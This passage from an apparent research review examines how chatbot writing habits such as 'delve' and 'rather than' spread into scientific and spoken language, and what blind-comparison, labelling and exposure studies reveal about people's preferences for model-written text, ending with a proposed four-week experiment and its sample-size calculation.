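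In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) found a higher figure for a single field, natural language processing (NLP), which studies how computers handle human language. They compared about 20,000 papers from 2020 to 2022 with about 17,500 from mid-2023 to the end of 2024, and 13% of the shared vocabulary had changed significantly in frequency. Some of this reflects new research topics, such as the fall of "embedding" and the rise of "prompt" as the field moved to different methods. But "use", "good" and "then" also became less common, while "utilize", "comprehensive" and "subsequently" became more common. When Miletić and Falk had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from 2022 papers, it also favoured the more complex words.

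Bentley, Vidiella and colleagues (2026) found in *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* that a few fashionable words can become more common with little change in a language's overall statistics. They built an index of AI-like style from dashes and the words "significant", "crucial" and "showcase", and it rose sharply in scientific abstracts from early 2023. Two standard measures changed only slightly: how steeply word frequency falls from the most common word to the rarest (Zipf's law), and how fast new words appear as a text gets longer (Heaps' law). The list of the most frequent content words did change faster than before, but that result is based on two year-to-year comparisons and could also reflect a shift in research topics.

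Plain words such as "happen" have declined in scientific papers, but Yakura and colleagues found no matching decline in podcasts in the words that ChatGPT avoids. Scientists and podcasters are different people, but the contrast suggests that much of the change in papers comes from models editing text.

### The rise of "rather than"

A newer habit is the construction "rather than". In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) counted it in 4,744 NLP papers from 2019 and 1,821 from 2026. Its frequency rose about sevenfold, from 0.134 to 0.993 per 1,000 words, and the share of papers containing it rose from 36% to 94%. Use of "instead of", which means much the same, fell by about a third, so the increase is not simply due to researchers drawing more contrasts.

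Zamaraeva and colleagues gave several models the titles and abstracts of real papers and asked for a full paper. Given 2019 abstracts, OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, used "rather than" about as rarely as the human authors had. OpenAI's much newer GPT-6-sol used it about 2 times per 1,000 words, and three recent Claude models used it 0.7 to 0.9 times. Given 2026 abstracts, the Claude models used it about as often as the human authors had. We would expect this if many of those authors had drafted or edited with such a model, so it doesn't show whether they now write "rather than" more often unaided. The podcast study doesn't settle this either, because it counted only single words. It is also uncertain why the models overuse the phrase, though raters' choices may be part of the reason.

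Two of the researchers, who review for NLP conferences, labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase as annoying or legitimate without knowing which papers they came from. In a random sample from 2026, 11.5% of uses annoyed one researcher and 8.3% annoyed the other, compared with 1.6% and none in the 2019 papers. A 2026 paper contains eight uses on average, so if each has a 10% chance of annoying a reader, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%. Both researchers had expected the 2026 uses to annoy them more than they did. Of the 138 uses that annoyed at least one of them, only 19 annoyed both.

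### Which habits people avoid

People have a reason to drop a word if it annoys them or they fear it makes them look like a chatbot. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) tracked how often words appeared in nearly 1.3 million scientific abstracts from 2018 to 2024. "Delve", "intricate", "realm" and several others began to decline around April 2024, just after researchers publicly named such words as signs of ChatGPT. "Significant" and "additionally" kept rising. Geng and Trotta had themselves named "significant" as a sign, but their paper drew far less attention, and the word is too common to arouse suspicion.

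New models could also have caused the fall, because they used "delve" less. Yakura and colleagues found that editing an abstract with GPT-3.5 multiplied the odds of the word appearing by about 380, compared with 40 for GPT-4o and 0.7 for GPT-5. Geng and Trotta reply that GPT-4o came out in May 2024, after the decline had started. For abstracts, that is a fairly strong argument that the fall began because people were avoiding the word, even if newer models contributed later.

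The timing is less helpful for podcasts, because "delve" peaked in mid-2024, about when GPT-4o became free. The later drop below the control looks like avoidance, since people who had only stopped encountering the word would be expected to return to their old rate of use, not fall below it. But the last six months of podcast data come after the release of GPT-5, which uses "delve" less than people do, so some of the shortfall could be people following the newer model.

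Authors who avoid words associated with models may still be using a model. Geng and Trotta had GPT-4o-mini revise abstracts with an instruction not to use "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" or "showcasing". The words became rarer but did not disappear, and such an instruction doesn't change the rest of the model's style. Zamaraeva and colleagues drafted parts of their paper with Claude and report removing ten uses of "rather than" by hand. Most authors seem less careful. In 793 papers with more than one version online, the phrase was slightly more frequent in the latest version than in the first. When GPT-6-sol revised its own papers, it used "rather than" a little less but "X, not Y" much more, so it kept drawing contrasts in a different form.

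Rare, showy words are the easiest to notice because hardly anyone used them before. Stock constructions become noticeable when they recur several times in one paper. Common words attract much less attention. Few readers would suspect an abstract for containing "significant", and even fewer would notice the slow decline of "is" and "are" that Geng and Trotta found. In the picture game, 97% of participants failed to spot the chatbot's word choices even as they adopted them. People may also keep saying a word after they notice it. "Showcasing" became less common in abstracts after researchers pointed it out, but use of "showcase" stayed high in podcasts, perhaps because a speaker has no draft to search for suspicious words.

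People who avoid words associated with models can also judge others unfairly for using them. Two other members of the "rather than" team judged whether short passages came from a person or a model. They found passages containing the phrase more machine-like than other passages from the same papers, yet neither could tell GPT-written passages from human-written ones from 2019 better than chance. A careful writer who has always liked the phrase may now look like a chatbot user. Yakura and colleagues similarly worry that the marked words may come to suggest a lack of skill in people who rely on models to write formal English as a second language.

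People who avoid a word because chatbots overuse it have also been influenced by chatbots. A rater who rejects an answer for containing "delve", when the word would not have bothered them in 2021, is no more independent than one who has grown fond of it. But the two raters would have opposite effects on training. If raters mark down the habits they recognise, later models will lose those habits, and the loop will correct itself on the words that people watch for. It would not correct the overuse of words that people don't watch for, such as "significant".

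## How far people prefer model-written work

Complaints about AI writing are a poor guide to how people rate it. Someone who dislikes the word "delve" may still choose an answer that contains it because that answer is clearer or more complete. Blind comparisons, in which participants choose between a person's version and a model's without knowing which is which, are a better guide.

### Health articles and scientific papers

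Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations*, ran a blind comparison of health information. They had GPT-4 and two other models write articles about false COVID-19 claims that professional fact-checkers had rebutted in 2020. They then selected 167 pairs of human and model articles of similar length, so that readers wouldn't simply pick the longer one. Ninety-nine adults in the United States compared five pairs each. Readers preferred the model's article on clarity in 62% of the 495 comparisons, and by almost the same share on completeness and persuasiveness. On completeness, they preferred the human article in about 30% of comparisons, and the rest were ties.

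The preference is clear, but the human articles may not have been typical. The fact-checkers' articles averaged 765 words, and the matching kept only those between 250 and 400. Zhou and colleagues also didn't check the model articles for accuracy. They note that models tend to cite reputable sources even when the citation is wrong or invented, and that readers took such citations as a sign of professionalism. The 62% figure measures which articles readers preferred and is very weak evidence of which were more reliable.

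Scientists show the same preference when they judge papers in their own field. Miletić and Falk gave 20 NLP researchers 200 of the passages that GPT-3.5 had edited, each beside its original, and two researchers judged every pair. They rated the edited versions clearer (by 0.38 standard deviations), more exciting (0.26) and slightly more authentic (0.12), while the difference in trustworthiness was too small to be sure of. Yet the five researchers who were interviewed afterwards mostly spoke negatively of AI writing. These five may have rated the edited versions less favourably than the other 15 did, but they said they were unsure which version the model had edited, so they could hardly have marked it down consistently.

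This pilot study probably overstates the preference, because Miletić and Falk picked the pairs from the 300 in which the two versions differed most, and their prompts had often asked GPT-3.5 to make the text clearer.

### Expert and general readers of fiction

For literary prose, preference depends on who is reading. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers from creative-writing degree programmes to produce passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 prize-winning authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions. Then 28 experts with creative-writing degrees and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of passages without knowing which were written by AI. In a second condition, covering 30 of the authors, the researchers fine-tuned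 ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of the author it had to imitate.

| Share choosing the model's passage | Experts: closer to the author's style | Experts: better written | General readers: closer to the author's style | General readers: better written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a prompt only | 29% | 27% | 51% | 57% |
| Model fine-tuned on the author | 74% | 58% | 80% | 70% |

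The percentages for prompted models follow from the paper's odds ratios, which look more dramatic. When experts judged quality, the odds of choosing the model's passage were 0.13 times the odds of choosing the human one, which means they chose the model's passage about 27% of the time.

Experts rejected the models' default prose nearly three times out of four, but mildly preferred a model's prose after the model was fine-tuned to write like one author. They judged blind in both conditions, so the change was probably due to something in the default style rather than a dislike of machines. Among passages from models that were only prompted, the more strongly an AI-detection program flagged a passage, the less likely experts were to choose it. General readers were much less sensitive to this. The program flagged 97% of passages before fine-tuning and 3% after. Clichés and other measurable habits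 of style accounted for only about 16% of the experts' penalty on flagged passages, so most of it remains unexplained.

The experts had also written the human passages. None of them judged their own work, but they may have favoured the kind of writing that their degree programmes teach. They agreed with one another about quality far more than the general readers did, scoring 0.41 against 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The general readers' 57% is an average over people who mostly made different choices, so it does not show a shared taste for AI prose.

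Earlier studies of fiction had seemed to contradict one another, with lay readers often preferring model-written stories and critics preferring human-written ones. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) reanalysed five datasets containing 1,471 stories and the ratings of 101 readers. For each reader, they trained a small program to predict that reader's preferences from 17 measurable features of the text. The readers fell into two groups: one, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to readability and a varied vocabulary, while the other, mostly experts, gave more weight to how themes develop, rhetorical variety and the emotional course of the story.

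However, the experts and lay readers in these datasets read different stories. Some experts compared models with fiction from *The New Yorker*, while a group of business students compared a small model with film synopses by average writers. The stronger human writing that experts saw could explain much of the split between the two groups. The study by Chakrabarty and colleagues gives better evidence about this split because both groups judged the same kind of material.

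Models also do worse on originality. Marco and colleagues summarise a comparison in which the best models of 2023 matched or beat writing students on fluency and coherence, but the students were still better at creativity and subtle humour. They also cite a finding that preference training such as RLHF lowers a measure of originality by about 30%. The measure is based on how much of a text someone could reconstruct from snippets on the web. We would expect such a drop if most raters reward readable text and few reward surprising text, though other parts of the training could also cause it.

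People can rank the same texts differently depending on the question they are asked. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), raters ranked well-being advice that began as Reddit comments or GPT-4o answers and was then edited. Human comments edited by a model ranked first for best advice overall, but GPT-4o's own advice ranked first for long-term benefit. Human comments edited with expert guidance ranked last on both questions, although raters were least likely to suspect that AI had written them. Length may explain part of the ranking, because the model's own edits made comments longer, while those edited with expert guidance stayed close to their original length.

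### Paintings and pictures

The preference extends to images. In *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025), van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues paired 50 lesser-known works by famous painters with images in a similar style from DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator. They showed the pairs to 127 Australian university students, who did not know that any of the images were AI-generated. The students chose the AI images more often than chance, with an effect of 0.48 standard deviations. If their scores were normally distributed, about two thirds of the students chose AI images more often than human ones.

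A second group of 137 students, who were asked to spot the AI image in each pair, also did better than chance. The AI images they spotted most easily tended to be the ones the first group had liked most, so people may like some of the features that give AI images away. Students with more experience of art were no less inclined to choose the AI images, but the sample had only modest knowledge of art history, so the experiment doesn't show how professionals would judge. The pictures were only 200 pixels wide, which hides brushwork and small errors.

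A much larger test found a much weaker preference. In 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten showed its readers 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-made, and asked which ones a human had made and which they liked best. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed the responses of all 11,123 participants. AI-made pictures made up 55.6% of the participants' favourites and 52.2% of the other pictures they judged. With so many participants, the gap of about 3.5 points is unlikely to be chance, but it is small. It also depends on which pictures were chosen, since the organiser had removed AI pictures with obvious defects.

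### What changes when people know the author

In most earlier research on AI art, researchers told participants whether a person or an AI had made each work, and participants liked a work less when they believed it came from AI. To separate the effect of the work from the effect of the label, researchers need to show the same works to some people without labels and to others with the labels swapped.

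Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one trivial story in 99 styles. GPT-4 rewrote the story in 30 of these styles, and 556 people chose whether the original or GPT-4's version fitted each style better. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, used the same design for more ordinary writing, asking online workers to compare human and AI versions of encyclopedia introductions, news summaries and persuasive paragraphs.

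| Share choosing the AI version | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary styles (Haverals and Martin) | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Rephrased introductions (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% |
| News summaries (Zhu and colleagues) | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% |
| Persuasive paragraphs (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% |

In all four tasks, the AI version had a slight lead without labels and lost it when the labels were correct, although the literary styles were then close to a tie. Swapping the labels gave the AI version its largest lead, so the label had a bigger effect than the text. Zhu and colleagues found that preferences shifted by more than 30 points even with the plain labels "Human Generated" and "AI Generated", so the effect doesn't depend on naming a celebrated author, as the literary label did with Queneau. The raters in that study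 earned about half a dollar per task, so some may have used the label as a shortcut.

Labels seem to matter less when readers can check the text themselves. One of Queneau's exercises bans the letter "e", and GPT-4's version contained it nine times. Participants did not choose that version more often when it was labelled as human-written. Six of 33 chose it with that label, compared with 12 of 31 with the correct label.

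The penalty also varies between people. *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable average difference in how 254 readers responded to short stories labelled as AI and the same stories with a human label or none, though the sample was too small to detect a modest effect. Readers who disliked AI were less willing to recommend the AI-labelled stories, while those who liked it applied little or no penalty. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) describes earlier research in which regular AI users tended to see AI authorship as a benefit, while less experienced people were more likely to find it cold.

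When work is unlabelled, people are more likely to think a person made it if they like it. In the picture test, respondents judged their own favourite to be human-made 77% of the time, while others judged the same pictures human-made 55% of the time. Even among respondents with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-made favourite, and four fifths of that group believed a person had made it.

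The text itself can also affect readers' ratings more than the label does. Chen and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Porter and Machery on ten poems, five by poets from Chaucer to the present and five by ChatGPT. Readers who knew nothing about who wrote the poems gave the AI poems 5.30 out of 7 and the human poems 4.18, a gap of 1.12 points. Other readers rated the same ten poems 0.81 points higher when told that named poets had written them than when told that an AI had. Much of that 1.12-point gap may be due to how easy the poems were to read, since Chaucer and Eliot are difficult for a casual reader.

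AI judges are even more sensitive to labels. When Haverals and Martin gave the literary comparison to 13 models, the models chose GPT-4's version 49% of the time without labels, 30% with correct labels and 64% with swapped labels. Developers who use AI feedback would benefit from hiding where each text came from.

Raters who produce preference data usually compare two model answers, so an "AI" label would apply equally to both. A general liking for AI or human work therefore matters much less than which differences between the answers they reward.

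### The features that win comparisons

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) relates people's ratings of AI answers to features of the text, and finds the strongest association with length. Answers one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher. The same increase in lists and headings was associated with scores 1.93 points higher, while the same increase in refusals or disclaimers was associated with scores 2.14 points lower. The association with length was even stronger in conversations about controversial topics.

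These are correlations, and longer answers often contain more information. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) found that they also tend to have more formatting, based on votes from Compar:IA, a French site where users compare anonymous answers from two models. When length, formatting and language were analysed together, much of their apparent influence overlapped. Bold text and a varied vocabulary had the most stable links with winning.

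Isolating the effect of length requires changing the length and nothing else, which *JudgmentBench* (2026) came close to doing. In its original comparisons, raters chose the output designed to be better 67% of the time, but that output was also the longer one in 99% of pairs. The longer output won 64% of the pairs with the smallest gaps in length, and wider gaps didn't reliably increase its chances, although they should have if raters had simply been rewarding length. Twelve raters then judged some of their pairs again with the lengths reversed, but this still couldn't separate a bias towards length from a preference for substance, probably because it is hard to shorten an answer without removing something useful.

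Readers preferred the model's health articles even though both versions were about equally long, so length can't be the whole explanation. They told Zhou and colleagues that they liked articles that began with the main point and left out side issues, and that they found some of the human articles scattered, angry or accusatory. They also praised the models' everyday language, although the model articles scored as harder to read than the human ones on standard readability formulas. A clear layout may have made the model articles feel easier to read than their sentences were.

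There is less evidence that people reward a confident tone. The model-written health articles expressed less certainty than the human-written ones, yet readers still preferred them, and differences in certainty did not predict which article a reader preferred. Model-written articles were more likely to seem persuasive when they appealed less to authority than the human-written ones they were compared with. People do rate answers lower for refusals and disclaimers, but they can dislike a noncommittal answer without wanting one that sounds certain.

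People seem to prefer answers with a neutral tone. *HumT DumT* (2025) measured how human-like the tone of an answer is, and found that the answers people chose in existing preference data scored about 4% lower than the ones they rejected. The chosen answers were also less warm and more socially distant. For greetings, though, people preferred a slightly more human-like tone.

Some writing habits that irritate readers are also more common in the answers raters prefer. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* examined preference data in which human raters modestly favoured answers containing "rather than", and did so more consistently than AI judges. The comparison controlled only for length, so the phrase may accompany other qualities that raters like. A rater choosing between two answers may also see the phrase only once or twice, too rarely to find it irritating. Small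 preferences like this still matter in training because a reward model can exaggerate them.

### No earlier measurement to compare

Each of these experiments measured people's preferences once. Most of the text comparisons took place after ChatGPT's release, when many participants had probably already read a lot of AI writing. Zhou and colleagues recorded their participants' age, gender, ethnicity and education, but not how often they had used a chatbot.

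A 62% preference for the model's health articles doesn't show whether using chatbots has changed what readers prefer. Readers might have shown the same preference in 2021. It might also have risen from 50% because people now find a familiar layout clearer, or fallen from 70% because they grew tired of that layout. To find out, researchers would need to have the same readers judge similar pairs of articles before and after a period of using chatbots, and compare them with a group that had not used chatbots.

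## Whether the preference reflects quality or an acquired taste

People may prefer model-written answers for several reasons, ranging from the quality of the answers to years of familiarity with their style. These causes look the same in a blind comparison, but they should differ in which people have the preference and whether it lasts when they look at the answers again.

### Four explanations

The simplest explanation for the preference is that model-like answers are better, for instance because they are more complete or better organised. If so, experts should prefer them at least as strongly as other people do, since experts are best placed to recognise a good answer.

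People may instead favour whatever is easy to take in. Reading a smooth text is pleasant, and readers can mistake that pleasure for a sign of quality. This effect should be strongest in quick judgements and weakest among experts, who are used to difficult texts and look for other qualities in them.

A third possibility is that developers trained the models to suit tastes people already had, which is what RLHF is designed to do. OpenAI's first raters made their choices before ChatGPT existed, so they can't have acquired much of their taste from models. People with similar tastes should like the result, but others may not.

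Finally, exposure may have created the taste. If so, people who had never read a chatbot's answers would have no preference for them, and the preference would grow with use, at least until people tired of the style.

| Explanation | People never exposed | Heavy users | Experts | After reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answers are better | Prefer them | Same as light users | Prefer them at least as strongly | Preference holds or grows |
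| The answers are easier to process | Prefer them | Same, or slightly stronger with practice | Weaker preference | Preference shrinks |
| Developers selected models to please existing tastes | Prefer them if they resemble the raters | Same as light users | Depends on how far they share the raters' taste | Preference shrinks if the raters chose quickly |
| Exposure created the taste | No preference | Stronger, until they tire | Depends on exposure more than expertise | Little change |

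More than one of these causes can apply at once. Raters in 2022 may have rewarded a clear layout because it was useful or because it was pleasant to look at, and developers then built models that produced more of it. A person may also start choosing bullet points because they are quick to read, then keep choosing them out of habit. For the loop through people, the important question is how much exposure adds to the other three causes.

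The first column of the table would be the most informative, but it is now hard to test because nearly all potential participants have read a chatbot's answer. Those who haven't probably differ from everyone else in other ways too.

The evidence on experts depends on the kind of text. Writing graduates rejected the models' default literary prose nearly three times out of four, which makes it unlikely that the prose is simply better. General readers chose it as better written in 50% to 62% of trials, depending on the model, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues. This difference is consistent with a style that is easy to read or suits the average rater. But NLP researchers preferred model-edited passages in their own field, so quality may still explain the preference in explanatory writing.

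### What repeated exposure does to liking

In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc proposed the mere-exposure effect, in which encountering something repeatedly is enough to make people like it more, even without any reward or argument in its favour. Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect* lists his three lines of evidence, which linked how common words are to how favourably people rate them, contact between people to attraction, and familiarity with music to liking it. In the usual experiment since then, people see new, neutral items different numbers of times and then rate how much they like each one.

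Psychologists disagree about why repeated exposure to a thing makes people like it more. One account, summarised in *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings*, is that people first warm to a new thing as they learn that it is no threat, and later get bored with it, sooner if it is simple. Another is that repetition makes a thing easier to process, and people experience that ease as liking. If this is right, ease and exposure are not fully separate explanations of the preference for model-like answers. A page of headings and short bullet points may be easy to read partly because we have read thousands of pages like it.

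A 2017 meta-analysis of 268 curves relating exposure to liking found that liking rises with repeated exposure, peaks and then falls. *Headlines win elections*, which applied the idea to fictitious news media and voting, reports that the increase in liking is reliable at about ten presentations and can reverse for some kinds of material at 30 or more.

These figures probably don't apply directly to chatbots. The laboratory studies mostly repeat the same item, whereas a chatbot's answers share a style but have new content each time, which should delay boredom. Applying the figures to chatbots also assumes that liking for particular items spreads to new items in the same style. If the figures did apply, most regular users would already be past the peak, because a daily user reads 30 answers within a week or two.

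Repeated exposure doesn't always increase liking. Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, had people smell the same odours in several sessions. Ratings rose for neutral and mildly pleasant odours but did not change for unpleasant or very pleasant ones. *The Psychologist* describes a study that found no such effect with faces. In a 24-person experiment reported in *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, people preferred easily processed portraits to more challenging ones both times they rated them, and exposure made no measurable difference.

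Smells are very different from prose, but the result for odours suggests a guess about who would acquire the taste. Chatbot prose is mostly smooth and inoffensive, so many readers find it mildly pleasant, and exposure had an effect on odours in that range. Someone who strongly dislikes the style would probably not come to like it by reading more of it.

The timing of ratings also matters. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* reports that liking tends to rise in studies where people see the items first and rate them later, and to fall in studies where they keep rating as the items repeat. Ordinary users, who read hundreds of answers and rate few of them, are closer to the first design, while professional raters, who judge one answer after another, are closer to the second. The same exposure might therefore make users like a style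 more while making professional raters tired of it.

### Evidence that people reward ease

Readers find model-written text easier to read, at least in short samples. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o continue passages from a large collection of Czech writing. They showed 254 Czech speakers the model's continuation beside the original one, each about 100 words long, and asked which was easier to read. Participants picked the human text about 30% of the time. They also tended to assume that the easier text was the human one, so a bias toward text they thought was machine-written can't explain the result.

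The choice of human texts may partly explain the result. The collection includes speech and internet writing as well as edited prose, and a transcript of someone talking is harder to read than a model's tidy imitation of it. The result also concerns only how easy the texts are to read, and people can find a text easy without thinking it good.

One experiment shows that ease of reading can affect judgements of quality even when the words are identical. In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025) asked 297 people to imagine writing with an AI tool that continued a passage for them. The researchers fixed the continuations in advance and randomly assigned how each one appeared on the screen. When the letters appeared in order at 600 words per minute, slightly faster than most people read, participants rated the quality of the text at 0.96 on average, on a scale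 from −2 to 2. When the letters appeared in random order until the text was complete, the average was 0.61. The effect was small, but the researchers had expected no difference.

This kind of advantage should fade when people think harder. A review by Bianchi, Branchini and colleagues (2025), *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, describes a two-stage model of how people come to like art. The first stage is an immediate response of pleasure or displeasure. The second, which leads to interest, occurs only if the viewer chooses to engage with the work more deliberately. According to the review, people who know little about art tend to prefer figurative pictures, while those with more expertise are more likely to appreciate modern art.

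If the two-stage model applies to chatbot answers, a smooth answer would win the first stage but could lose the second. A direct test would have the same readers choose between answers immediately, then again a day later after writing out their reasons. If they kept choosing the chatbot's answer, ease alone would be a poor explanation for their preference.

### What heavy users like and notice

If exposure creates the taste, heavy users should have a stronger one. The same experiment on text speed offers some evidence for this. People who used AI writing tools every day found the generated text more comfortable to read than less frequent users did. People who used them daily or weekly also trusted the AI more than those who used them monthly or less.

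The link between frequent use and comfort is weak evidence that the taste is acquired. Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman present it as an exploratory finding, and frequency of use accounted for less than 1% of the variation in comfort. Their test also treated 2,970 ratings from only 297 people as independent, which overstates the certainty of the result. The study was about text speed, so participants' ratings of whether "the way the text appears" was comfortable may have little to do with style. People who find generated text comfortable also have more reason to use it every day, so the taste could have come before the use.

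Other heavy users seem to have become more critical. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid people to read articles and say whether a person or a model had written each one. Five readers who often used language models for writing and editing caught 92.7% of GPT-4o's articles and rarely flagged a human-written one. Four readers who didn't use models for writing caught 56.7% and wrongly flagged about half of the human-written articles. Across all 300 articles in the study, the majority vote of the five frequent users was wrong only once, even though some articles had been paraphrased or rewritten to sound human.

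The frequent users mostly relied on favourite words such as "crucial" and "testament" and on formulaic structure. They also often mentioned a lack of originality, which Russell and colleagues define as how creative or engaging an article is. This suggests they found many of the articles dull. But they were asked to identify the author, not to say which article they preferred, and a reader can find an answer predictable and still choose it because it is useful. There were also only five of them, and people who edit for a living may dislike formulaic prose regardless of their exposure to AI.

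It isn't clear how far this skill extends to ordinary users. Milička and colleagues found no link between how often their participants used AI and how well they recognised its writing. Differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. The Czech participants saw much shorter texts and reported their use of language models for any purpose, while Russell and colleagues recruited people who wrote with them. Practice with feedback did help the Czech participants. Those who were told the right answer after each pair were correct 65% of the time, compared with 55% for the others, though they found the models' texts just as easy to read.

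Heavy and light users are hard to compare because heavy users may recognise the model's answers. Those who do are no longer choosing blind, and authorship labels alone can shift preferences by more than 30 percentage points. If heavy users chose model answers less often, they might be bored with the style or they might disapprove of AI. To tell these apart, researchers would have to ask participants afterwards which answers they had recognised.

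### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

Comparing heavy and light users can't show what exposure does, because people choose how much to use a chatbot. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues avoided this problem in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) by assigning exposure at random. They altered the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 model to vary how relationship-seeking it was, meaning how much it joked, claimed feelings and tried to build a bond with the user. The five resulting versions ranged from cold and formal to very warm. Of the 3,534 British adults in their trials, 2,028 were assigned to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 had a single conversation and returned a month later.

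After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. In the first session, they found the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because engagement ratings had fallen by about 0.17 points per session for the warm versions and risen by 0.19 for the cold ones. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the two at any time.

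Attachment showed the opposite pattern. Sadness when the conversations ended was about 6 points higher with relationship-seeking versions, and it grew over the month, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. These versions also increased people's intentions to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the urge to have more of it.

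The trial gives mixed support to the idea that exposure creates a taste. People grew to like a style more after at first finding it less appealing, as the mere-exposure effect predicts, but they also tired of the style they had liked more, as overexposure predicts. Another possible explanation is that each participant knew only one version and, with nothing to compare it with, drifted towards their usual rating for a chatbot, whatever its manner. Having participants choose between a warm answer and a cold one would have ruled this out.

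The result matters for preference data because a thumbs-up after a conversation measures something like liking, while a count of return visits measures wanting. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in training overestimate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run. That fits the third explanation, in which training selects for what people like at first. The trial didn't test layout or vocabulary, so it is unknown whether the same holds for headings, bullet points or favourite words.

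### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have randomly exposed people to a model's ordinary style for weeks and then measured whether they prefer answers in that style. The picture game randomised a chatbot's words, but only for minutes, and then had people choose words to use themselves. The trial of relationship-seeking chatbots lasted long enough, but its participants rated one chatbot instead of choosing blind between answers. Combining the two designs would come close to the experiment needed.

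Participants would first choose between pairs of answers with the same content and about the same length, written in two different styles. The researchers would then randomly assign each participant a chatbot that used one of the two styles, to use for their normal tasks over the next four weeks. Participants would choose again immediately afterwards and a month later, on new topics and without knowing where the answers came from. Finally, the researchers would ask whether they had recognised their chatbot's style.

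Giving the second group another style works better than asking it to avoid chatbots, because many people wouldn't comply, and even those who did would read model-written text elsewhere. Using at least one style that current chatbots don't have would also help. People have already had years of exposure to the familiar style, so four more weeks of it may change their taste very little or only bore them more, and researchers could wrongly conclude that exposure never mattered. An experiment with an unfamiliar style would show whether exposure can create a taste, but not how much of today's taste came from exposure.

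The experiment would have to be large. Suppose that one group chooses a style 50% of the time and the other, after exposure to it, 52.4%. That is about the size of the preference for model-favoured words that Juzek and Ward considered large enough for training to amplify. The number of judgements needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(z_{0.975} + z_{0.80})^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

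where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two shares. The values $z_{0.975} = 1.96$ and $z_{0.80} = 0.84$ come from the normal distribution. They give a two-sided test at the 5% level an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The top of the fraction is about $7.85 \times 0.4994$ and the bottom is $0.024^2$, so each group needs about 6,800 judgements.

That figure assumes that every judgement comes from a different person. In practice each participant would make several, and someone who likes bullet points in one pair will tend to like them in the next, so 20 choices by one person contain less information than 20 choices by different people. Chakrabarty and colleagues had 10,920 judgements from 544 readers, about 20 each, and adjusted their margins of error for this reason. The usual correction multiplies the sample by

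$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of judgements per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between two judgements by the same person. With 20 judgements each and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95. Each group then needs about 13,300 judgements, or 664 people. If the correlation were 0.2, it would need more than 1,600 people. Nobody knows the right value in advance, so a pilot study would have to estimate it.

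On the more favourable assumption, the whole experiment needs about 1,330 people. It would have to recruit about 1,500 if 11% dropped out, as they did in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues. That trial had over 2,000 participants, so a well-funded group could afford this experiment. A developer could run it for less money, since it already has the users and can change how its chatbot writes.

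### When an acquired taste should count

If the experiment found that exposure shifts preferences, the shifted choices would not be independent, but they might still be worth training on. A mother's choice between two answers about honey, for example, can improve after she learns something true. A paediatrician could check that fact, but for taste we need another way to tell learning from habit, and philosophers have proposed several.

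Suppose a history teacher used to prefer explanations in connected paragraphs, but after a year of using a chatbot, she prefers headings and bullet points. Whenever she compares two answers about the causes of the First World War, she now chooses the one with headings and bullet points.

David Hume, in his 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*, held that some people are better judges of art than others. Good critics notice fine details, have long practice, have compared many works and are free of prejudice, and their shared verdict sets the standard. On this view, the teacher's new taste counts as evidence of quality if the year made her a better critic of explanations. It may have if she read many answers of both kinds and noticed which ones made clear how one event led to another. It probably didn't if she read little besides bullet points, because she would have had practice but little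 to compare them with.

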